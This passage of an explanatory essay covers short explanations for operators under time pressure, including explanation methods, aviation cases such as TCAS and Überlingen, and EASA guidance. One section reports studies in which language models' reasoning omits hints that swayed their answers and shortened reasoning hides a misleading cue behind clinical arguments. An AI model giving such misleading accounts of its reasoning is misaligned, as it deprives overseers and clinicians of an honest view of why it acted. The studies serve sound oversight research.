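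Rules tend to get longer when the decision is close. The income model put one man just over the threshold, at 57%. The rule for him needed nine conditions, including his age, occupation and marital status, which is more than anyone could check in a few seconds.

The stated precision also depends on the cases used to measure it. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) applied Anchors to decision trees, which are simple enough for the precision to be calculated exactly. They requested 95% precision, but the averages ranged from 32% to 97% across seven datasets and two ways of sampling. Part of the shortfall arises because the exact calculation treats every combination of input values as equally likely, while Anchors normally samples from realistic data. On several datasets, though, the precision remained low even when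 Anchors also sampled all combinations with equal probability.

In a control tower, a rule that holds in 95% of cases in ordinary traffic could fail regularly in a thunderstorm. The precision figure needs a label stating the conditions in which it was measured.

### Sufficient reasons and what they cost

A *sufficient reason* offers a stronger guarantee. It is a set of inputs *S* that settles the recommendation by itself, whatever values the other inputs take:

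for every possible case x: if x matches the present case on S, then f(x) = f(present case)

The reason is *minimal* if dropping any input would break the guarantee. A minimal reason isn't always the shortest, because a different, smaller set of inputs might give the same guarantee.

Guaranteed reasons are often too long to read in a hurry, so researchers also use a probabilistic version that allows some exceptions:

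Pr( f(x) = f(present case), given that x matches it on S ) ≥ δ

Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that has three inputs and 32 possible cases. Fixing the first and third inputs guarantees the answer. Fixing only the third leaves 16 cases, 15 of which have the same answer. The third input alone is therefore enough if the designer accepts a δ of 93%.

In larger trees, the reduction in explanation length varies a lot. For 254 emails with long explanations, a spam filter's guaranteed reasons averaged 10 features. The average fell to about 5 at a δ of 95% and about 3 at 90%. For a model that recognises letters, lowering δ from 100% to 90% cut the average only from 8.9 features to 8.4.

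Finding the shortest reason at 95% took an average of 13 seconds for the emails and 220 seconds for the letters, on an ordinary laptop. A faster procedure starts with all the features on the relevant branch of the tree and drops them one by one as long as the probability stays high enough. It took about 0.01 seconds, and its reasons were almost as short.

Finding the shortest guaranteed reason is much harder for neural networks. The number of proofs required can double with every extra input, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), and each proof is itself a hard computation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) puts the practical limit for optimal reasons at tiny networks with 20 to 60 processing units.

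Bassan and colleagues avoid the problem by using a neural additive model, in which each input passes through its own small network and the model adds up the results. The algorithm first works out how far each input could push the total towards the opposite answer, and it can do this for all inputs in parallel. It then sorts the inputs and finds the cut-off by repeated halving, so 20 inputs need about five further proofs instead of up to a million. However, such a model can't represent inputs that matter only in combination. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to additive models that include combinations. The new method was the fastest on average in most tests, but it needed a stricter definition of sufficiency, and its explanations were the shortest in only a minority of tests.

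A reason can be proven sufficient for a recommendation and still mislead. In the landing example, suppose that each of the six factors is either present, with the contribution in the table, or absent and worth zero. The system recommends a new sequence whenever the total is above zero. Speed and gap together contribute 2.1, and the factors against a new sequence total at most 2.0, so those two guarantee the recommendation. No other pair does. "Too fast, gap short" is therefore the shortest reason with a mathematical guarantee, yet it suggested 89% when the model's estimate was 62%.

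The guarantee covers the direction of the decision but not the margin, which could be as small as 0.1. It also covers only the model, so if a faulty sensor reports the wrong speed, the advice is wrong even though the proof is valid.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can introduce errors when it puts correct feature attributions into words. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models each person's data and the three largest Shapley attributions behind a decision about them, such as a refusal of credit. The models' explanations included plausible but false statements, which certain feature values tended to trigger. As a result, the explanations were less accurate for some social groups than for others, but using a more faithful language model removed these differences.

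Software can catch many such errors before an operator sees them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a check in which a language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each feature from the text, and ordinary code compares them with the original numbers. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested an earlier check of rank and direction. That check flagged every text produced from deliberately scrambled attributions. It also flagged 8 of 60 unaltered texts, 7 of which contained a real mistake or an ambiguous phrase. But this kind of check doesn't look for missing evidence, so "Too fast, gap short" would pass.

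If the language model both makes the recommendation and explains it, there are no attributions to compare the explanation with, so researchers introduce a known influence on the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Then they count how often the model mentions the hint in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering.

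In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with the highest from a DeepSeek model released in December 2025. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, the average was only 53.9%. A clinician who types a suspected diagnosis into the question could therefore get it back with reasons that look independent of the suggestion.

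These rates are approximate. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to come from the classification method alone.

A language model's final answer is much less informative than its chain of thought. In a keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. The usual way to shorten a model's explanation is to hide the chain of thought, so an operator with only seconds to read would not see most of these mentions.

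Even a chain of thought that mentions all the right things may not be what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts the removal tests to this problem. One test alters the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably took its answer straight from the question without using the reasoning.

### Whether shorter reasoning reveals less

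Developers also train models to reason in fewer words, which saves time and money. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three such training methods on three small open models and compared 15 versions with shorter reasoning to the originals.

To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict the trained model's answer to a similar case, first without its chain of thought and then with it:

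gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Gain is the reduction in wrong predictions as a share of the original errors, so an improvement from 70% correct to 79% is a gain of 30%. The original models' gains ranged from 29.8% to 38.4%, and 11 of the 15 shortened versions had significantly lower gains. One model's reasoning text became about 70% shorter, and its gain fell from 38.4% to about 21%. Another's became 65% shorter, but its gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

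The training reduced faithfulness partly through missing words, but mostly by making the models less consistent. One model had predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers for the same patient varied more between runs. Its gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, which someone reading only the explanations would not have noticed.

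Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading cues to 150 medical exam questions, such as a sentence claiming that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. A separate model then read the chain of thought and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, most shortened versions scored no more than 0.1 below the original. The tightest limit, about 500 tokens, lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2, with one falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

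One question described a 15-year-old who develops rigid muscles, a temperature of 39.1 °C and a very high carbon dioxide reading after surgery. The correct treatment is dantrolene. When given a cue that doctors usually choose cyproheptadine, both the original model and its most heavily shortened version wrongly chose that drug. The original's explanation gave the cue as the reason, which would have exposed the error to a hurried clinician, but the shortened version's gave a clinical argument instead. Among the model's answers that followed the cue, the share in which the cue appeared to play no part rose from 6% in the original to 40% in the shortened version.

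Moderate shortening therefore seems fairly safe for spotting outside influences, but heavy shortening doesn't. Even the short chains of thought ran to 350 tokens, or about 260 words, which would take an operator over a minute to read. This experiment didn't test cutting them to 20 words for a display.

### Summaries of records

Language models also shorten the evidence, as when they summarise a patient's notes for the doctor taking over. Such a summary can be accurate about the record but unfaithful to the recommendation, for example if it omits the blood test on which the recommendation depended. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers often confuse agreement with the source text and agreement with the model's reasoning.

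Even when few sentences contain errors, a whole note can have a substantial chance of containing one. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a count by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If inventions occur independently, a 20-sentence note has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one.

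Other counts differ widely. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). Both models invented facts and omitted relevant ones, though the average error had little potential for harm. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found that smaller open models did badly on reports of stroke operations, with hallucination rates of 23–25%. The most common hallucination was naming the wrong side for the affected blood vessel. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* found 19 invented facts and only one omission in a Japanese hospital's discharge summaries.

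The closest case to an operator's work is *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, which tested summaries of urgent calls between doctors about patients with a serious type of heart attack. Plain inaccuracies were uncommon, and raters often praised the summaries for leaving out irrelevant talk. But several times, a summary said a drug had been given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A receiving team that believed this might withhold a dose the patient needs. Two of the 31 summaries put events in the wrong order, and raters more often noticed that useful test results, history or examination findings were missing.

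The model also added its own conclusions. For example, it inferred from the pulse and blood pressure that a patient was stable. These conclusions may have been right, but the receiving doctor could mistake them for a colleague's judgement.

### What developers and operators can check

Some kinds of shortening can be checked exactly before deployment, but others allow only an estimate of how often they go wrong. The last column of the table lists errors that an operator could plausibly notice in a few seconds.

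| Short explanation | Check before deployment | Error an operator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Top reasons from an additive model | Exact: calculate the gap between short and full versions on past cases | A cited speed or pulse that contradicts the instrument |
| Rule with a stated precision | Estimate: measure precision on new cases, including rare conditions | A condition that the present case doesn't meet |
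| Sufficient reason | Exact for small or specially designed models: prove it within set limits on the inputs | A cited value that is plainly wrong |
| Language model's wording of attributions | Mostly automatic: compare rank, direction and value with the numbers | A headwind described as a reason for an aborted landing |
| Language model's own reasons | Estimate: plant cues and count how often the text mentions them | A false statement about the present situation |
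| Summary of a record | Estimate: have experts compare a sample with the originals | A drug listed as given while the full syringe is still on the tray |

Operators can catch an error quickly when the explanation makes a specific claim about something they can see, but users often don't inspect explanations at all. Operators can't detect missing counter-evidence, a hidden cue or an exaggerated weight by checking an instrument, so developers have to address these problems beforehand.

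For an additive model, the software can check each shortened explanation before displaying it. It calculates the probability implied by the top two reasons and compares it with the model's actual estimate. If the two differ by more than a set limit, such as 10 percentage points, it adds the strongest evidence on the other side and a phrase about how the evidence balances. The landing example has a gap of 27 points, so it would get the ten-word text. An aircraft that is far too fast would still get the short text, leaving the controller an extra 1.5 seconds.

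## Explaining before, during or after the action

Developers can shorten an explanation to fit the time available, or move it to a time when the operator is less rushed, such as a training course, the quiet minute before a change, or the debriefing. Moving it keeps the critical seconds free, but the explanation may then not help with the decision at hand.

### Five times to explain

| When | What it costs | Errors it can prevent |
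|---|---|---|
| In training | Course hours, refreshers, and new lessons after a software update | Trusting the system in conditions it handles badly |
| Before the action | Interruptions, some of them for events that never happen | Surprise, and plans that clash with the system's |
| With the recommendation | Seconds that the operator could spend on checking | Following wrong advice, or hesitating over right advice |
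| After the action | Time in the debriefing | Making the same mistake again |
| On request | The time to ask, wait and read | Mistakes by operators who already have doubts |

Training can help explain a system's recommendations without any text on the display. ISA's developers could teach controllers that it may be weak in unusual wind. On a gusty day, a controller who knows this has a reason to check the radar whenever the magenta box appears. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this *latent explainability*, because operators use what they learned earlier to work out the system's reasons. But training can't provide details of the current situation, such as that BAW412 is flying too fast.

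Operators also learn by watching a system at work. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers two software agents directing simulated traffic and asked them to think aloud. The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant. The controllers noticed that one agent, Hawk, was too cautious about an aircraft catching up with another that was only 12 knots slower. They might recognise the same behaviour quickly in live traffic, but the study set no time limit and didn't test this.

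The second agent, Falcon, displayed its plans for the aircraft in advance. The controllers saw the benefit, but one of them called it "a lot to interpret". Early explanations also depend on forecasts. If ISA announced likely sequence changes a minute ahead and only 60% of them happened, four in ten announcements would take up attention for nothing.

Explanations given after the event can use slow methods, since a debriefing leaves time for a calculation that takes 17 minutes. Explanations given on request take none of the operator's time unless the operator asks for one, but an operator who is confident in a wrong recommendation has little reason to ask.

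### Before or after: driving experiments

Some of the most direct comparisons of timing come from driving simulators. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du and colleagues (2019) had 32 people ride in a simulated automated car under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterward, and an explanation beforehand with the option to approve or reject the action. People trusted the car more and had a stronger preference for it when the explanation came before the action. Anxiety and workload didn't differ.

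In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) tested a simulated car that braked automatically. The message always came before the braking, but its content varied. People drove poorly when the message only described the action ("The car is braking"). They drove better when it gave only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and they preferred this message. Messages with both the action and the reason produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

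In *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) tested explanations given after the event with 40 drivers. The simulated car sometimes handed control back to the driver, and one group was then told why. These drivers felt they understood the system better but didn't trust it significantly more.

Giving drivers a reason early therefore seems to help them, even if it is only two words long. The evidence for professional operators is much weaker, because the participants were ordinary drivers. More trust is also an improvement only if the car is reliable, and none of these experiments measured how often people caught its mistakes. Someone riding in an automated car may want an explanation mainly to avoid being surprised, whereas a controller needs one to judge whether the advice is right.

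### A command without reasons

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners has almost no time to explain its advice. It warns a crew that another aircraft is dangerously close and tells them whether to climb or descend. Engineers wrote its rules, which don't change with experience, so it isn't machine learning.

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio equipment that reports their altitude. It then estimates the time left, with extra rules for aircraft that are closing slowly:

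time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a command, called a *resolution advisory*, when two jets are 35 seconds from meeting. Jets closing at 900 knots are 8.75 nautical miles apart at that point. At the lowest altitudes where TCAS gives commands, the threshold is 15 seconds.

About 10 to 15 seconds before TCAS tells the crew to climb or descend, a voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the display marks the other aircraft. The crew looks for it and gets ready, but doesn't manoeuvre on this warning alone. If the danger remains, TCAS compares a climb with a descent and normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The voice then gives a command such as "Climb, climb", and the display shows in green how fast to climb. TCAS assumes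 that the pilot will start to respond within 5 seconds, or 2.5 seconds if the command changes later.

The command comes without reasons, although the traffic warning before it serves as a brief explanation. There is hardly time for more. A standard climb of 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet every second. With 15 seconds left, a pilot who responds after 5 seconds gains about 210 feet, allowing for the time the aircraft takes to build up its climb. Spending another 5 seconds reading a 20-word explanation first would reduce the gain to about 85 feet.

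*Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, states that pilots must follow the command immediately, even if it contradicts an instruction from air traffic control. According to OPSGROUP, the international rules make an exception for a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall.

Many pilots don't follow TCAS commands correctly. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, used radar recordings to measure compliance in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022). According to the controllers' federation IFATCA, crews in core European airspace correctly followed only 38% of the commands over 12 months, and in 34% of cases they manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the command, but crews were still flying almost a third of them incorrectly, and the share of excessive reactions had doubled.

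Radar data have limitations, and *TCAS RA Survey* reports that earlier estimates from other sources of the share of commands pilots didn't follow ranged from 1% to 35%. Even rare failures to follow commands matter. Safety analysts reviewed 90 losses of separation over Europe in 2015 and put seven in the most severe class. In two of those seven, a crew hadn't followed a TCAS command, and only luck prevented a collision.

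The figures don't show that crews disobeyed because they weren't given reasons. A pilot may be startled, misread the display, or see an aircraft outside and decide there is no danger. FlightGlobal reports that the pilots' federation IFALPA warns against relying on that visual check, because the aircraft in view may not be the one on the display.

The main remedies don't add reasons to the command either. IFATCA recommends regular training in how TCAS works, how to respond and what its limits are. Version 7.1 of the TCAS software replaced the confusing phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Airbus built its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50 Sky Shades.

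### Conflicting advice over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. In Zurich, a single controller was working two positions while maintenance limited the warning and telephone systems. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing's.

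The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. The controller did not know about the TCAS commands and repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the commands began, killing all 71 people on board.

In its 2004 report, Germany's accident investigation bureau found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, including on whether a crew should follow TCAS or the controller. The international rules have since been clarified to give TCAS priority. Crews must also tell the controller when they are following a TCAS command, so that the controller doesn't issue a conflicting one.

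A brief explanation might have prevented the collision. "Other aircraft will descend" takes less than two seconds to say, and it would have given the Tupolev's crew a strong reason to climb. But when both aircraft have TCAS, the commands are always meant to be complementary, so crews can learn in training that the other aircraft will be told to do the opposite. They still have to believe this when a person is telling them to go against the TCAS command, which is a good reason to practise that conflict in a simulator.

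A crew can't know from training what the other aircraft is doing. The Boeing's crew heard only instructions to descend, and later to descend faster, while the Tupolev was descending too. Knowing this could have been valuable, but a crew would have had to interpret it within seconds and might have switched to the same new maneuver as the other crew. Version 7.1 of TCAS instead improved how the system detects such cases and reverses its commands.

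### How ACAS X chooses a command

TCAS has a successor, ACAS X, whose logic is harder to put into words. Its developers describe a possible encounter by the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time left. They estimate how likely each situation is to lead to every other, and assign costs to collisions, commands and reversals. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach:

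Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of choosing action *a* in situation *s*. It equals the immediate cost *c* plus the expected cost of the situations *s′* that might follow, each weighted by its probability *P*. The minimum reflects the assumption that the action *a′* at every later step is the one with the lowest expected total cost.

As a simplified example, suppose ACAS X assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to a collision and 10 points to a command. If the risk of collision is 3% without a command and 0.5% with a command to climb, the expected penalty is 30 points without the command and 15 with it, so ACAS X issues the command. If the risks were 1% and 0.2%, the expected penalties would be 10 and 12 points, so it would not issue the command.

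The developers store the results in a table before the aircraft flies. During a flight, the software estimates the situation about once a second, allows for uncertainty in the measurements, and looks up the action with the lowest penalty. The method is mathematical optimisation, using probabilities and penalties that people chose, rather than machine learning in the usual sense. However, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the tables of a related version for drones.

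A crew could understand "traffic converging" at once, but those words would not explain why climbing was better than descending or waiting, because ACAS X bases that choice on an average over many possible futures. A more faithful explanation would take far too long to read. Crews can still learn beforehand what the system takes into account, how to respond to its commands, and that those commands can change.

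### The European objectives

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024) gives developers objectives for explaining machine learning systems to operators. The objectives apply once AI helps someone decide, for example by recommending a diversion airport, but not to systems that only improve what a person perceives, such as a better traffic display. Developers first identify which outputs need explaining (objective EXP-10). The table shows how the next seven objectives might apply to ISA.

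| Objective | What the developer should do | Possible application to ISA |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-11 | Make the explanation clear and unambiguous | Name the aircraft that caused the change |
| EXP-12 | Make it useful for judging the advice | Mention the speed, which the controller can check |
| EXP-13 | Choose the level of abstraction, meaning how much detail to give | Use four words when ten seconds are available |
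| EXP-14 | Let the operator adjust the detail, if the system allows customisation | Let experienced controllers choose a shorter text |
| EXP-15 | Decide when the explanation appears | Show it as the slot numbers start to blink |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation or more detail on request | Show the predicted landing times after a click |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Test whether speed really caused the change |

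For EXP-12, EASA lists information that might be relevant, including the system's goal, the factors it weighed, its data sources and any trade-off between safety and cost. An operator with ten seconds to act couldn't use a display that included all of this, so developers have to select the information that helps the operator judge the advice. EASA suggests no method for meeting EXP-17, which leaves developers with the imperfect tests of faithfulness described earlier.

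Under EXP-13, the amount of detail in an explanation depends on the operator's expertise, the situation and the operator's trust in the system. EASA says operators who trust the system may accept less detail. That saves time, but an operator who trusts a poor system too much would then get the least help in finding its mistakes.

EASA recommends telling the operator beforehand if an action will affect the operation. For example, if an AI system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will fly differently and the change could startle them. An explanation can also come afterwards, to restore the operator's situation awareness or because the operator asks for one.

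### Is there really "no need or benefit"?

In the same passage, EASA says that a real-time explanation will have "no need or benefit" in a time-critical situation. Yet under EXP-13, it says that operators in more time-critical situations need concise explanations to understand and follow the system's decisions. The two statements are compatible if the first is about emergencies with a few seconds to act and the second is about decisions like ISA's, but EASA doesn't give a time threshold between the two.

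The claim also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In an invented example of 1,000 urgent decisions, operators follow every recommendation if they get no explanation. With an explanation, they catch half of the wrong recommendations, but they also reject 2% of the right ones and act too late in 10 cases. All errors do equal harm.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected | Late actions | Net change in good outcomes |
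|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | −29.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 19.8 | 10 | −24.8 |
| 5% | 25 | 19 | 10 | −4 |
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 10 | +22 |
| 20% | 100 | 16 | 10 | +74 |

The explanation breaks even when just under 6% of the advice is wrong. If it took less time to read and caused no late actions, it would break even at just under 4%. Real systems will have different numbers, but EASA's claim is safest when the advice is more reliable than a hurried operator's check of it.

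TCAS comes fairly close to this. It has one narrow task, uses a few measurements, and its developers have tested it against huge numbers of simulated encounters. Pilots also have separate warnings for terrain and stalls. The Patriot computer's advice in 2003 was wrong, so an explanation could have been useful even though time was short.

Whether an explanation helps can also depend on conditions. If a system is wrong 1% of the time in ordinary weather and 20% of the time in a thunderstorm, the table implies that explanations do harm in the first case and help in the second. A warning such as "Wind outside tested range" might work better than a list of reasons, since it takes just over a second to read and gives the operator a reason to be sceptical. In two further objectives, EASA similarly calls for timely information about unsafe operating conditions and training in how to respond to it.

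Finally, the claim depends on people following good advice without being given reasons. The TCAS figures cast doubt on that, even for professionals with a clear rule to follow. A short reason might reduce hesitation, as "Obstacle ahead" seemed to do for drivers, but this needs testing with crews before anyone adds words to an emergency command.

### Later drafts and their legal status

None of these objectives is legally binding. EASA says Issue 2 isn't definitive guidance, although the agency may refer to it when assessing individual projects.

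A formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It sets general specifications for trustworthy AI and keeps explanation for operators as one element. In trade publisher Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says this kind of explanation and human-centred design are key to operators understanding a system's limits and intervening safely. Operators can learn the limits in training, but to intervene they also need to recognise in time that the system has reached one.

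The proposal would also prevent safety-related AI from learning while in service. Developers would instead train it offline and release controlled updates. This would make it more practical to explain the system during operator training, because what operators learn would remain true until the next update.

EASA also seems to be treating over-reliance more as a design problem. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show the topic moving from the ethics guidance to the human-factors part. The pilots' groups ECA and IFALPA want firm requirements. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) calls for transparent, explainable systems and for trust that matches a system's reliability.

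*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal is to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, explanations under the draft should still give the operator the right information, in the right detail and at the right time, and the draft still isn't definitive guidance. The main change is its wider scope, which EASA (2026) says now includes advanced automation, where the person responsible may be somewhere else or not present at all. Someone who steps in only after an alert hasn't been following events, so the explanation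 would have to describe the situation as well as the reason for the alert. In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says more generally that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can interpret the output, override it and stay alert to over-reliance. Its obligations for AI in regulated products have been postponed to 2 August 2028, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). In aviation, however, these requirements take effect mainly through EASA's own rules, which are still being prepared. Large aeroplanes already have to meet a human-factors specification for cockpit design, but EASA noted in Issue 2 that European rules had no equivalent for air traffic control equipment, which includes ISA.

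## How much detail an operator can use

EASA wants the level of detail in an explanation to suit the situation, but leaves developers to decide how much a hurried operator can use. The amount depends on what the detail is about and how much work it saves, as well as on its length.

### Aims, reasoning and predicted outcomes

Many experiments on display detail use a model of three *transparency levels* that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. At the lowest level, a display shows the system's aims and what it proposes to do. The next level adds the reasoning behind the proposal, and the highest adds the outcomes the system predicts if the operator accepts, including how uncertain they are. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing.

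For ISA, "BAW412 to second place" would state the proposal, "approaching too fast" would give the reasoning, and "KLM321 leaves two minutes later" would give the predicted outcome. Together they are 12 words long and take 3 seconds to read. So a short text can reach a high transparency level, while a page of feature attributions may cover only the reasoning.

If only four words fit, they should probably give the reason. The blinking slot numbers already show the controller what ISA proposes, and a reason such as speed is easier to check on the radar than a prediction. A controller who has accepted the change and is planning the next few movements may find the prediction more useful.

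Researchers apply the levels loosely. In the vehicle experiments described below, the "predicted outcomes" are mostly a graph of how rain or traffic changes each vehicle's scores, which other researchers might call reasoning. Comparing studies by what was on the screen is safer than comparing them by the level the researchers assigned.

### Designing for reading time

HAIKU, the European project that produced ISA, instead sorted its explanations by how long they take to absorb. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach, which started from a psychological theory that people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail. McDermott and Folds had already used the theory in 2022 to design military command displays with six levels of detail.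 The shortest gave the main claim in about 10 seconds, and the longest took more than an hour to absorb.

The HAIKU team analysed the controllers' tasks, shortened the times and removed levels that controllers didn't need. Each of the four remaining levels includes the content of the levels above it in the table. The second example follows the project's template, and the others are invented.

| Level | Target reading time | Content | Example |
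|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5 seconds | Overview of expected traffic | "Next 30 minutes: 7 arrivals, 5 departures" |
| 2 | Under 10 seconds | The new order and the main reason for it | "Expected time to use the runway: 14:32. 2' before KLM321" |
| 3 | Under 1 minute | The data that led to the change | "BAW412 is 5 miles out at 160 knots, 20 above normal. It will land 15 seconds earlier than expected, so the gap is too short for KLM321." |
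| 4 | 1 to 5 minutes | A log of all changes, for the debriefing | "14:30 BAW412 from third to second, speed. 14:41 …" |

Controllers open levels 1, 3 and 4 with a mouse click. This approach, called *progressive disclosure*, shows a short explanation first and more detail on request. Controllers asked for it in early consultations because at peak hours they might have time only for the new sequence and a brief reason, but could look at the steps behind it when traffic was calm.

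An optimisation program takes the predicted landing times and looks for the order in which the last aircraft finishes using the runway soonest. Two successive runs sometimes give different orders, even though no aircraft has landed or taken off and the controller hasn't changed anything. Fixed rules then fill in a template.

The template in the table gives the time BAW412 will use the runway and the aircraft it will precede, but not the reason the order changed, so it doesn't direct the controller to the speed on the radar. The line in Stroeve and colleagues' later description of ISA, "BAW412 approaching too fast", is more useful and takes 1 second to read instead of 2.5.

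The reading times are targets, not measurements, and the level 2 target is too long for an urgent change. ISA's slot numbers blink for ten seconds, so a controller who took nine seconds to understand the message would have one second left to refuse the change. A controller could not use level 3 at all for such a change.

ISA shows a controller the least detail when a change is most urgent. But if people think about near events in concrete detail, as the theory holds, an imminent landing should call for the most concrete display. The controller's limited reading time justifies ISA's design better than the theory does.

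When Venditti and colleagues wrote their paper, controllers had tried these levels only in early sessions with simple prototypes. The project had scheduled a final validation with a realistic prototype for the end of 2025. The useful measurements would be how long controllers take to understand each message in heavy traffic and how often they then reject a bad sequence.

### Twelve seconds or twenty-five

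A research group at the University of Western Australia has tested the effect of detail in a long series of experiments with a simulated defence task. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others can spot it. Lower scores are better, and percentages show how much each score matters for the mission. Obstacles on a vehicle's route, such as rain or traffic, change its scores. A decision aid recommends one of the vehicles, but it sometimes overlooks an obstacle or miscalculates its effect.

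The following mission is invented, but works in the same way.

| | Importance | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 45% | 20, plus 6 for rain | 24 |
| Ease of spotting | 45% | 30 | 26 |
| Fuel use | 10% | 12 | 15 |

In the rain, vehicle 2 is better on travel time and ease of spotting, which together account for 90% of the importance. If the aid does not account for the rain, it rates vehicle 1 better on travel time and fuel, which make up 55%, and wrongly recommends vehicle 1.

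The low-detail display shows the recommendation and how much weight the aid gave each score. The high-detail display adds a bar for each score, with a symbol for every obstacle the aid took into account and the number it added or subtracted. It also marks the better vehicle on each score. A participant could catch the error in the example because the travel-time bar for vehicle 1 has no rain symbol, while the map shows rain on its route.

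Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used this task to compare deadlines of 25 and 12 seconds. With more detail, participants used the advice more accurately, trusted the aid more and found it more usable. With the shorter deadline, they were less accurate and reported a higher workload. They also detected fewer of the aid's errors, according to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). The extra detail did not cancel the effect of the deadline.

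Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people with 25 seconds choose correctly in 80% of missions with little detail and in 85% with a lot. With 12 seconds, the figures fall to 72% and 77%. Detail adds 5 points under both deadlines, but the shorter deadline lowers accuracy by 8 points at both levels of detail. If detail protected people against time pressure, the 77% would be closer to 85%.

Developers therefore shouldn't remove the detail from a display just because the operator has only 12 seconds, but they also can't expect detail to make up for lost time. It is less certain that detail helps equally under both deadlines, because an experiment usually needs far more participants to find a difference between two effects than to find the effects themselves.

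In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students had up to 25 seconds per mission and took about 11 on average when they decided correctly. A 12-second limit would cut many of their decisions short but leave most people time to look at the graph. A 5-second limit might make the graph useless.

### When more detail saves time

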